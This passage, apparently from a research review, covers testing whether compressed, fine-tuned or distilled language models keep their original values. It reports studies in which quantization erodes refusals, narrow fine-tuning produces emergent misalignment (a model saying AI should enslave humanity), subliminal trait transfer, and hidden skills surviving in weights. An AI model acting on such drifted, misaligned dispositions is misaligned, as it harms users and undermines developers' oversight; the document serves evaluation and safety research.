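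Uncertainty again predicted which answers changed. On most sets, 10% to 20% of the original's uncertain answers flipped, compared with less than 2% of its confident ones. On one set, where the models were nearly certain that they should decline to answer, fewer than 1% flipped. When Hua and colleagues trained a model to be less certain before quantizing it, more of its answers flipped. This suggests that uncertainty causes flips, although the training may have changed other things too.

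Biased answers about particular groups also became much more or less common even when the totals stayed stable. Biased answers about short people fell by 14.1% in one 4-bit copy, and biased answers about men rose by 18.6% in another. Checking whether a copy is as fair as its original therefore requires enough questions about each group to examine each group separately.

### Whether a compressed copy still refuses

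In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) audited 51 combinations of six small models with various number formats. In nine of them, measures of text quality stayed within 2 points of the original's or improved, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. In the worst case, a 4-bit copy of a one-billion-weight Llama model, the quality score rose by 8.5 points while the refusal rate fell by 68. An AI judge produced most of the labels, but a second judge relabelled 11,470 answers and confirmed all nine cases.

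Seven of the nine were among the 11 copies made with GPTQ or AWQ. In another common family of formats, refusals changed by less than 3 points at 4, 5, 6 and 8 bits, though one of the six 4-bit copies failed the audit's overall safety review.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, added the kind of control that the BBQ study lacks. When Kaya reran two of the unchanged originals at temperature zero, every reply checked was identical, so the noise floor from rerunning was zero. But 8-bit copies, which predict text almost exactly as well as their originals, still changed the judged outcome for 3% to 10% of prompts. The changes went in both directions, with no significant net shift. A tester can therefore use an 8-bit copy as a second baseline and check whether the 4-bit copy's outcomes shift further in one direction than the 8-bit copy's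 do.

Two of the three models exceeded that mark, in opposite directions. Kaya gave them 400 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get round a model's refusals. A Llama model with 3 billion weights complied with 45.0% of them at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm. In a separate stress test designed to weaken refusal, a Qwen model's rate of harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. Kaya, the only human labeller, found a larger rise of 19.4 points, but that estimate is very imprecise. The third model, a newer Qwen, showed no significant shift in either test, and in the stress test its copy was equivalent to the original within 5 points.

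To find out where the two shifts came from, Kaya built versions of both models with artificial errors as large as the rounding errors. When the errors were shuffled or random, the shifts averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of every real error also reversed the estimated shifts, though neither reversed shift was significant on its own. The direction of the change therefore seems to depend on the pattern of errors, not just their size. With errors half the real size, the Llama model already complied 5.8 points less often, but its perplexity on the original's replies was only about 0.5% higher, so a perplexity check would probably have missed the change.

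These studies concern stereotypes and refusals. None of them tests whether a compressed copy still weighs loyalty against preventing harm as the original did, so they can't replace testing the copy on dilemmas where the two conflict.

### Why results don't carry over to another copy

A tester can learn little about how a particular file will behave from the name of the compression method. Kadadekar's AWQ copy of the 3-billion-weight Llama model refused harmful requests 23 points less often than its original. Kaya's AWQ copy of a model of the same name and size showed no significant shift on jailbreak prompts. The two tests used different prompts, but the copies also had different rounding errors because two people had made them with different software. A tester should therefore run the exact file that users will get.

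In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods and found that their errors tended to be largest on the same texts, with an average correlation of 0.82. If this also holds for dilemmas, those on which one compressed copy erred most are a good place to start when checking the next, though the new copy may err in a different direction.

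Results from one size of model are also weak evidence about another. Larger reward models had fewer flips, but Hua and colleagues saw no consistent advantage for larger models on social bias. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, offer a reason why size might even hurt. They damaged the parts of a network that retrieve a name from earlier in a sentence, then measured how much the other parts compensated. For the same initial damage, a model with 410 million weights recovered completely, while one with 12 billion still showed about three-quarters of the loss. They found a similar pattern when they rounded or pruned those parts. Retrieving names is very different from weighing values, but the result makes it risky to test a small model and assume that a larger version will tolerate compression equally well. Good scores can also hide internal damage. In a study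 they cite, 7-bit rounding degraded 18.7% of a model's active features while its perplexity improved.

### Repairing the loss

The simplest remedy is to round less. No 8-bit copy in Kaya's study shifted significantly after correction for the number of tests. In Hua and colleagues' study, 8-bit rounding significantly changed only about 2% of overall bias scores, compared with 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods. An owner who doesn't have enough memory for an 8-bit copy can try several 4-bit copies and keep the one closest to the original. The final test then needs new items, because the chosen copy will have done well partly by chance on the items used to choose it.

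Other remedies change the quantization itself. Wee and colleagues start from two versions of a model, one before and one after the training that made it safe and helpful. Before rounding, they adjust the network to minimise

loss = (KL divergence from the trained version) − 0.75 × (KL divergence from the untrained version)

The first term covers the 500 tokens to which the trained version assigns the highest probability, and the second covers the 500 whose probabilities training changed most. Minimising the loss therefore makes the copy more like the trained version and less like the untrained one. The process needs no special safety data, and for one 7-billion-weight model it took 26 minutes instead of 22.

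On a safety benchmark, the trained version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.6 and the untrained version 50.3. A copy made with the best existing 4-bit method scored 57.5, and one made with the new method scored 60.1. For a Qwen model, the new method raised the score only from 66.5 to 66.8, while the original scored 69.4. These are average accuracies, which can hide flips in individual answers. The second term of the loss also rewards distance from the untrained version, so the loss is not generally lowest where the copy matches the original. A copy might, for example, score better by becoming more cautious than the original.

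*Q-resafe* (2025) patches a copy after quantization, while *Q-realign* (2026) combines the safety repair with the quantization step. According to Wee and colleagues, *Q-resafe* needs extra curated data and must keep some weights at higher precision. Its tests are unusually thorough, with 49 replies to each harmful request under different sampling settings. For one Llama 2 model, lowering the temperature from 0.9 to 0.7 was enough to get past a refusal. A tester should therefore compare a repaired copy with the original at every temperature users can select, and include harmless requests to check that the repair hasn't made the copy refuse too much.

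## Checking a copy that has been trained further

Fine-tuning, unlike compression, is meant to change how a model behaves, so the tester has to separate the changes the owner wanted from unintended ones.

Fine-tuning a model for a routine task, such as answering staff questions about hiring and performance reviews, may also change its political views on other subjects. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on only 50 examples, with answers that read like a human-resources consultant's and tended to explain individual problems in structural terms. The model's views moved left on subjects the examples never mentioned, about 90% as far as those of a model trained on 200 left-leaning economics answers. Its maths score stayed within a point of the original's, so a check of skills would have missed the change.

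### Why training for one purpose moves other values

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the example answers more probable. The same weights help produce the model's answers on every other subject, and ordinary fine-tuning has no penalty for changing those other answers. If a shift in general outlook makes the examples more probable, training may well produce one. Graham and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, in which the model picks up the identity that the examples suggest and carries it into other subjects.

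Their experiment with food-safety advice fits this explanation. They kept the facts accurate but rewrote the answers in the voice of a wellness magazine. The model trained on these answers pushed back less when users described dangerous delusions (its score fell from 0.74 to 0.58).

Further training can also weaken what a model learned earlier, regardless of what the new examples suggest. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes models that were trained on 60,000 harmless educational samples about chemistry. Their scores on tests of values fell, and the success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought that rate back to about 2%. In a different set-up, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models kept roughly the same level of misconduct throughout further harmless training. An owner therefore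 can't assume either that harmless data will preserve a model's values or that it will damage them.

### Which stage of training moves values most

Developers usually turn a raw language model into an assistant in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on example answers. Preference optimization then uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, to make answers like the better one more likely. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked how models' positions changed during both stages.

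They asked 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, and collected five replies to each. GPT-4o then gave every reply a probability of supporting, opposing or being neutral on the topic. A model's stance probabilities are the averages of these figures over all its replies on a topic. Two measures follow:

drift magnitude = (stance probability after training) − (stance probability before)

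drift time = (steps until the stance probability is within the 95% confidence interval of its peak or low point)/(total steps)

If the probability of support for immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the drift magnitude for support is +0.15. If training lasts 1,000 steps and support is already close to its peak at step 90, the drift time is 0.09.

Supervised fine-tuning moved stances the most and did so early. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of artificial task instructions, raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.15 and hardly changed that of a neutral one. Developers use both collections to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions, but each model moved toward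 the most common stance in its training data. Of the relevant examples, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

Bhatia and colleagues call the drift during ordinary preference optimization minimal, but that seems to understate it. On climate change, one method raised support by 0.27 and another by 0.20, both larger changes than Alpaca produced on immigration. They attribute the generally small changes to the data, because the better and worse answers in a pair usually differ in style rather than stance. When they built pairs that took opposite sides, the method DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53. PPO, which penalises movement away from the starting model, left support unchanged.

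Supervised fine-tuning always came first in these experiments and started from raw models, so its position may explain part of its effect. Order can't explain all of it, because a second round of supervised fine-tuning also had a strong effect in a later study.

### How training exaggerates the majority view

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the mixture of opinions in the training data. They used OpinionQA, a collection of questions from American opinion surveys, and kept the questions on which two groups' most common answers differed. For Democrats and Republicans, this left 200 questions. For each pair of groups, they built 11 training sets, with one group's share of the answers rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points.

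They trained models on these sets in five ways: supervised fine-tuning alone, or supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. GRPO has the model generate several answers to a question and rewards those that match a target. Liu and colleagues then counted how many of a model's answers matched each party's, and calculated

agreement score = (Democratic matches)/(Democratic matches + Republican matches)

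On questions that the training covered, the models' answers were more lopsided than their training data. With supervised fine-tuning alone, one Llama model's score was on average 13.8 points further from an even split than the data was. At that rate, training on 70% Democratic answers would give a score of about 84%. Part of the difference comes from counting only the most likely answer, since a model that had learned a 70:30 split on every question would give the majority answer every time. Comparing full probabilities reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. On questions that the training didn't cover, the models moved in the same direction, but by less than the data would suggest.

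An owner who finds such a drift may try to remove it by training the copy on balanced data. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture worked from every starting point, but DPO on a balanced mixture left the models close to where they had started. When DPO and then GRPO followed supervised fine-tuning, no mixture restored an even split for 4 of the 11 Llama models. A drift that remains can pass to student models trained on the copy's answers.

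### Equal views that are not equally stable

Even if the repair works and the copy's answers match the original's again, they may change more easily under pressure. Liu and colleagues tested this on versions of the Llama model with known histories. They pushed each one towards the other party's answers and counted how many of the answers that had matched its own side switched. The table shows the average results for models with two stages of training:

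| View after first stage → final view | Prompt cites the other answer | Prompt orders the other answer | Last training update halved | 40 opposing examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neutral → Republican | 2% | 10% | 11% | 36% |
| Republican → Republican | 0% | 2% | 0% | 20% |
| Democratic → Republican | 2% | 6% | 48% | 35% |
| Neutral → Democratic | 9% | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Democratic → Democratic | 2% | 14% | 1% | 26% |
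| Republican → Democratic | 1% | 2% | 59% | 37% |

Some of the models that ended up Republican had been neutral after their first stage of training, while others had been Republican all along. An order to ignore the earlier instructions and give the Democratic answer changed 10% of answers from the first group and 2% from the second. The corresponding figures for models that ended up Democratic were 39% and 14%. A tester who checked only the models' final views would have put models with different histories in the same category.

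Training history may not explain the whole gap. Any agreement score below 0.4 counted as Republican, and the models that were Republican throughout probably had more extreme scores, because some of their later training barely moved them. Far fewer answers changed when the prompt only cited the other answer, sometimes as the view of most people or of researchers, than when it ordered the model to output that answer. The prompts that only cited it are closer to pressure on a value, because a model can obey an order without changing its mind.

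Models that had switched sides were hard to move with a prompt, so a tester who used only prompts might have judged them as firm as models that had never changed. But when Liu and colleagues halved the effect of the last training stage, about half of these models' answers returned to their earlier side. The earlier view was apparently still recoverable from the weights, and later training or editing might bring it out.

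A test of a copy should measure how easily its values change under pressure, as well as what they are. Suppose the original and the copy both advise keeping a secret in each of 500 dilemmas. The tester then repeats the dilemmas with an added message saying that most people would tell. If the original changes its advice in 10 dilemmas and the copy in 50, the copy gives in five times as often, even though the two agreed on every dilemma without the message. A tester with access to the weights can also give both models the same small amount of training against these values and compare them again. A copy that resists much more than the original has also changed, and may be harder to correct.

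### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad conduct can make it behave badly in quite different ways, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to say, in reply to unrelated questions, that AI should enslave humanity.

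The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions chosen because they had produced interesting behaviour, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Betley's team also trained models on secure code and saw no such effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that there was little effect in another control, which presented the same insecure code as serving an educational purpose. The code alone therefore can't be the cause, and what the examples imply about the author's intentions seems to matter.

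*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that emergent misalignment can also occur without bad code, after training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones, so an owner who relies on skimming the training data may miss the more harmful examples.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. One of their prompts was the unfinished sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model trained on secure code completed it with "end the friendship", while the same model trained on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the open models did in both training runs, and three more did in one. In a second experiment, however, training on reckless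 medical advice made all 12 models tested more misaligned.

When models were trained on code, the misconduct usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, an earlier version of the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task without a significant loss of alignment. Stopping early therefore seems sensible, but the earlier version still needs an equivalence test, like any other copy.

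Later results have been mixed. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of unrelated prompts after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. When half of the training data was ordinary chat, only one of six models in *Activation Oracles* (2025) showed a significant effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data and argues that it may not always reflect a stable change inside the model. The original's training also matters. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), a model that had first learned beneficial traits lost 0.08 on a broad alignment test after training on bad health advice, while a model without that preparation lost 0.36.

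These disagreements make it hard to predict whether a particular copy will be affected, but its owner only needs to know what happened to that copy. A single overall rate of misconduct is a poor way to find out. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misconduct separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They express each change as a share of the largest possible increase, so a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.2. They also scored the 104 resulting copies on Betley's eight questions. Among pairs of copies with exactly the same rate on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of misconduct. Copies trained on insecure code averaged zero on the eight questions, but their discrimination score had risen by 0.18.

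### Drift that reasoning hides

Kaplan trained a small Qwen model on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that were subtly harmful. He then tested whether the model would decline offers of more resources, access or autonomy than its task needed. Compared with a version trained only on correct advice, its rate of declining changed as follows:

| Harmful share of training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
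|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points |
| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points |

With reasoning on, the test could reliably detect only drops of about 3 points or more, and the model trained on 75% harmful advice showed no detectable drop. With reasoning off, the same model showed a drop of 30 points. Readings of its internal activations had also shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice in training increased. Companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a copy could pass its test and then behave much worse in use. This result comes from one small model, but checking another copy for the same problem only requires running the tests a second time with reasoning off.

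### A procedure for retesting

The owner should first write down which changes the fine-tuning was meant to cause. Everything else falls under the claim of preservation, and the tester can check it as follows:

1. **Preview the change.** Put a few of the training examples in the original's prompt and run the battery. In Graham and colleagues' experiments, this often showed the direction in which fine-tuning would move a model's views, though not how far. A clean preview proves little, since the same method gave no warning of the damage from insecure code.
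2. **Train a control.** Fine-tune the original on the same questions with neutral or correct answers, using the same settings. If possible, train both the copy and the control twice from different random seeds, because one run may be unusual.
3. **Run the battery on all three models.** Use the same items, wording and servers. Kaplan's readings of an unchanged model varied by up to 3 points between servers.
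4. **Test subjects far from the training data.** After training on medical advice, ask about money, friendship and power, and leave out medical questions. Include some items that should not move at all, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing. Report each value separately.
5. **Vary the conditions.** Test with reasoning on and off, and with prompts that resemble the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work on three common remedies for emergent misalignment, after which the misconduct still appeared in certain contexts.
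6. **Push.** Apply the same pressure to the original and the copy, and compare how often their answers change.
7. **Train again and repeat.** Give the original and the copy the same further dose of harmless data, then rerun the battery. If the copy's values now move much more than the original's, the match was fragile.

Whether the copy has kept the original's values is judged by comparing it with the original, while the control helps to explain any change. In one of Kaplan's tests, the original refused 87.1% of harmful requests, the control trained on correct medical advice refused 78.6%, and the copy trained on harmful advice refused 62.3%. The copy's refusal rate was 24.8 points lower than the original's. About 16 of those points came from the harmful content and the other 8.5 from fine-tuning itself, though with only 35 requests the smaller figure could be noise. Comparing the copy only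 with the control would have missed a third of the loss.

The control also needs checking, because "neutral" data may still shift a model's values. Graham and colleagues wrote a balanced set of economics answers, but the models trained on it ended up politically to the right of the original. Diluting the training data with general material may not remove a shift. When they mixed their left-leaning answers with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, about half of the shift remained.

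A loss of skill can look like a change in values here too. Domingues and colleagues flag any copy whose misconduct has risen while its average score on three skill tests has dropped by more than 5 points. One of their eight models, Ministral-3-14B, had an average drop above that limit and also the largest rise in misconduct, so part of that rise may be confusion. They also exclude incoherent answers, which became more common in every model after fine-tuning. A tester who does the same should report how many answers were excluded, because the remaining ones may not be typical of the copy.

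A pass applies only to the version tested. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 213 fine-tuned copies of two models with the originals and found that the changes varied in size and direction across copies and kinds of conduct. On average, the copies became riskier in many areas but safer on copyright. A company that retrains its model every month therefore needs to retest it every month, always against the same original.

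## Checking a model trained to imitate the original

A quantized or fine-tuned copy starts from the original's weights, so it keeps the original's values unless quantization or fine-tuning changes them. A distilled student starts from different weights, which may be random or come from a model that another company trained. Training then adjusts those weights until the student's outputs resemble the original's. Even a student with the original's design may reach the same answers by a different calculation. It will have the original's values only if its training, or the model it started from, supplied them.

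### Three ways to train a student

In the simplest method, the teacher answers a set of prompts and the student learns to give those answers a high probability. This needs only the teacher's text, so it works even if the teacher is a hosted model. In a richer method, the student learns from the probability the teacher gives every possible next token. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its next-token probabilities at each point. The student is then corrected in the situations its own mistakes lead to, which the teacher's text might never contain.

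When the student learns from full distributions, training minimises

loss = −(1/*T*) Σₜ Σᵥ *p*ₜ(*v*) ln *q*ₜ(*v*)

where *p* again stands for the original's probabilities (here the teacher's) and *q* for the copy's. The loss is lowest when the two distributions match. Suppose the original, faced with a dilemma about a secret, gives "keep" a probability of 0.6 and "tell" 0.4. A student with the same probabilities has a loss of 0.67 at that position, and one that gives "keep" 0.9 has a loss of 0.98. But if the student sees only one sampled answer, "keep", the loss is just −ln *q*(keep). It falls from 0.51 to 0.11 as the student goes from 0.6 to 0.9, so this example pushes the student towards certainty. Similar prompts on which the teacher happened to answer "tell" would push it back.

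Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, trained ten small student models on one sampled answer per question and found that the students' answers varied noticeably less than the teacher's. This doesn't always happen, since the students' answers in another of their experiments varied slightly more than the teacher's, but it is another reason to compare rates over repeated answers.

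Cui and Pei also added small random changes to the students' starting weights. The students then resembled the teacher less and differed more from one another, although they had all learned from the same answers. A good result for one student is therefore weak evidence about another student of the same teacher.

### Fidelity and performance

Developers usually judge a student model by its performance, which is a poor measure of how closely it imitates its teacher. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured the two separately in image classifiers in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*. When they trained a small network to imitate another of the same design on handwritten digits, the two agreed on over 99% of new images. When they used a larger network, again with a student of the same design, and photographs in 100 categories, agreement stayed below 80%. Students trained on relatively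 few images were more accurate than their teacher, which is possible only if they had failed to copy it. Training on more images brought students closer to the teacher and made them less accurate.

The poor match came from the training process rather than a lack of capacity, because a student with the teacher's design could in principle have had the teacher's exact weights. In a simplified version of the experiment, a student matched its teacher on only 79% of its training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started students from a blend of random weights and the teacher's finished weights. When the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the blend, students still disagreed with the teacher significantly. At 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%.

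Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, made a similar comparison for language models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. Distillation improved the smaller students' average scores by up to 10%. They then checked, on six sets of maths problems, whether students that scored higher also matched the teacher's final answers more often. They found no clear relation on four sets, and on the other two the higher-scoring students tended to match the teacher less often. On all six, they found no significant relation between a student's score and how similar its written reasoning was to the teacher's. They measured that similarity mainly by overlap in wording, which would miss the same argument in different words, but a measure based on meaning gave almost the same ranking.

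A student's benchmark scores are therefore poor evidence that it has kept the original's values. Data with no moral content can carry values, and the student might not have inherited everything in the teacher. Both points are easy to miss when deciding where to look for differences.

### Values can pass through data that never mentions them

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it:

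1. Give the teacher a system prompt saying that it loves, for example, cats.
2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every reply that contains anything other than numbers in the right format.
4. Fine-tune the student on the remaining replies, about 10,000 in this case. The student is the same model as the teacher but never sees the prompt about cats.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal, in 50 wordings with 100 answers each.

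The size of the effect varies greatly. In Nief and colleagues' tests on a Qwen model, the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with the best of their standard settings, while a preference for dolphins didn't transfer at all. Cloud's team found the effect consistently in OpenAI's models, but in the Qwen model only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. The numbers can carry a trait because a teacher that prefers cats occasionally picks a different digit from one that prefers owls. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, a 2026 paper on other kinds of data, reports that earlier work mostly removed the effect by leaving the rare positions where the digits differ out of training.

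A model trained to imitate the original might pick up priorities that none of its training prompts brought out, which would help if the aim is to copy the original's values. But this could hurt when the aim is narrower, since a company that trains its model on another model's solutions just to improve its maths might also import that model's priorities.

A favourite animal is hardly a value. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also points out that the usual tests can't tell whether a student has acquired the teacher's preference for owls, say, or only the concept, which would make owls come to mind more easily. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students also became fonder of things similar to the teacher's favourite, often more than they did of the favourite itself. A tester who looks only for the teacher's exact trait could miss these changes.

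### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud's team found no such transfer between models that had started from different random weights. They also proved a theorem about models with the same start, and a simplified version shows why the subject of the data need not matter. Let the teacher and student begin with identical weights, and let the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ. Let *J* be the matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each weight on each output used for training. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about *J*Δ, and one small training step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by

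step = *η* *J*ᵀ*J*Δ

where *η* sets the size of the step. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

Δ · step = *η* ‖*J*Δ‖²

Because a squared length can't be negative, the student moves at least slightly in the teacher's direction, whatever the prompts are about, unless the teacher's change had no effect on the outputs. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses an extreme case from the original research, in which a network has extra outputs that play no part in its task. A student trained to copy only those extra outputs, on random noise, still learns some of the task.

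The argument assumes identical starting weights, a small change in the teacher and a single small step by the student. If the two models start from different weights, their outputs already differ for many reasons unrelated to Δ, and the derivation fails. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that the theorem doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the start. The overlap that the theorem does guarantee may also be tiny. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that students' first updates pointed only weakly towards the teacher's trait, and that published demonstrations typically need tens of thousands of examples.

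### The dispute over LoRA

In June 2026, Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, a training method that saves computation by freezing the model's weights and training a small correction to them. A setting called the rank limits how complex the correction can be. In the test with wolves, the share of matching answers was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they used ordinary training, which updates all the weights.

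Transmission also depended on the system prompt. The student named a wolf in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same standard prompt used in its training, but in 12.9% when tested with no system prompt. Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an unstable channel for transmitting behaviour. The effect of the system prompt is another reason to test with the prompts used in training as well as those that users will get.

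Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found the effect only with LoRA. They trace it to a fixed shift in the teacher's activations, which the student learns to reproduce. Other models represent the same concept with a different shift, which would explain why the effect rarely transfers between models.

In October, Tang, Anand and Paulo replied with a counterexample in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). They trained all the weights of Pythia, a small model, without LoRA, and the preference still transferred. The transfer therefore doesn't require LoRA, though LoRA may make it much easier to produce in larger models.

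Tang and colleagues also tested the shared start. They trained thousands of students on numbers under many different settings, along with control students that learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers. They then counted how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---:|---:|
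| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the lower percentages are far above chance. For models with different starting weights and data order, 5,010 students beat every control, and chance would rarely have produced more than 586. So a shared start isn't necessary, but the typical effect was many times smaller without one.

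On-policy distillation needed less training. A few hundred distinct texts, each used several times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000. The strength of the teacher's preference did not reliably predict what the student would learn. When Tang and colleagues rewrote the teacher's training documents in the first person, the teacher's preference became stronger but less of it reached the student. A tester therefore can't infer a student's values from the teacher's test results.

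### Political opinions in students from other families

Liu and colleagues, whose study of post-training also produced models with known political leanings, tested something closer to values than a favourite animal. They took pairs of Llama teachers with opposite leanings, such as one that mostly gave Democrats' answers to survey questions and one that mostly gave Republicans'. Other pairs differed by religion or education. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from one of three ordinary tests: common-sense puzzles, exam questions or school maths problems. Small Llama, Qwen and OLMo models then trained on those answers, and Liu and colleagues calculated

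preference gap = (agreement score of one teacher's student) − (agreement score of the opposite teacher's student)

The gap was positive for every kind of teacher, student and test data, so students always leaned more towards their own teacher's side than the other students did. This also held on survey questions that the teachers' opinion training hadn't covered. The Qwen students showed the weakest transfer.

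The Qwen and OLMo students come from different developers than the teacher, so their positive gaps are evidence that a shared start isn't required. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only students that share the teacher's start. The opinions may also have passed through the ordinary meaning of the text, since answers to exam questions can express opinions and even a written solution to a maths problem can carry far more meaning than a list of numbers. Tang and colleagues make the same point about two other studies, in which preferences passed between model families through filtered text. A positive gap also doesn't show that either student ended up close to its teacher. Even so, an owner shouldn't assume that a student won't pick up a teacher's opinions just because the two models are unrelated or the data is only maths.

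### Traits the teacher doesn't show may be lost

The best evidence that a student model can fail to learn what its teacher never shows comes from research on unlearning, the attempt to remove a dangerous skill from a model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one on texts in both languages until the two models' outputs were almost the same. They gave the same training to a student that started with random weights.

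At this point all three models behaved alike, and none showed any skill in Korean. Lee and colleagues then trained each of them on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the new student learned it about as slowly as the model that had never seen Korean. An experiment with multiplication and division showed the same pattern. The old skill had apparently survived in the formerly bilingual model's weights, where comparing outputs couldn't detect it.

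They also tried the realistic case, in which standard unlearning methods had suppressed the teacher's Korean. New students learned to behave like the suppressed teacher but mostly did not acquire its hidden skill. In a variant, the student started as a damaged version of the teacher, with its weights partly replaced by noise. More damage generally made the hidden skill harder to recover, but repairing the student then took more computing.

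These experiments show that a new student can match its teacher's outputs without inheriting what the teacher has hidden. A value could disappear in the same way. Suppose the original keeps secrets but would reveal one to save a child, and no distillation prompt involves a child in danger. The student could learn to keep secrets without learning to make that exception.

The evidence for values is only indirect, however. Korean takes a lot of text to learn, whereas a language model's training data already includes many stories about saving children, so the student may make the exception without the teacher's help. In these experiments the student was also trained on Korean text, where it learned to imitate a model that couldn't handle the language, which is different from never encountering a situation in training. Most students trained to imitate language models also start from a model that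 someone has already trained. Where the distillation data has a gap, they will probably act on the starting model's priorities, which may look sensible but differ from the original's.

A student model is most likely to absorb traits that the data never mentions if it starts from the same model as its teacher, and most likely to lose traits that the teacher doesn't show if it starts from random weights.

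### Working habits that a student inherited

A student can pick up much of what its teacher does show. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) compared how often coding agents take steps such as searching, editing files and running tests. One of the agents, SWE-agent-LM-32B, is a Qwen model fine-tuned on records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at work. The comparison used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two agents take every kind of step equally often and 1 if they have no kinds of step in common. The divergence was 0.25 between this student and its teacher. It averaged 0.52 between different generations of the same model family, and was 0.53 between two set-ups of the same model with different surrounding software.

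Claude and the student also shared their most distinctive habit, creating a file and immediately running a test. But the student's steps were less varied than Claude's, and it was one of the easiest agents for a classifier to identify. The student again resembled Claude about as much when it failed as when it succeeded. By a finer measure, it shared 20.4% of Claude's patterns of tool use in the tasks it solved and 19.3% in those it failed.

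This evidence comes from a single pair of models, and the student had trained on exactly this kind of work. The habits are also not values, so a student could search and test just as Claude does and still be more willing to cheat when a task turned out to be impossible.

### Three checks for a student

**A control student trained from another teacher provides a baseline for agreement.** Two models can agree often just because most competent models would make the same choice. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained a second student in the same way from an unrelated teacher and measured how often it agreed with the first student's teacher. In many cases, it agreed nearly as often as the first student did.

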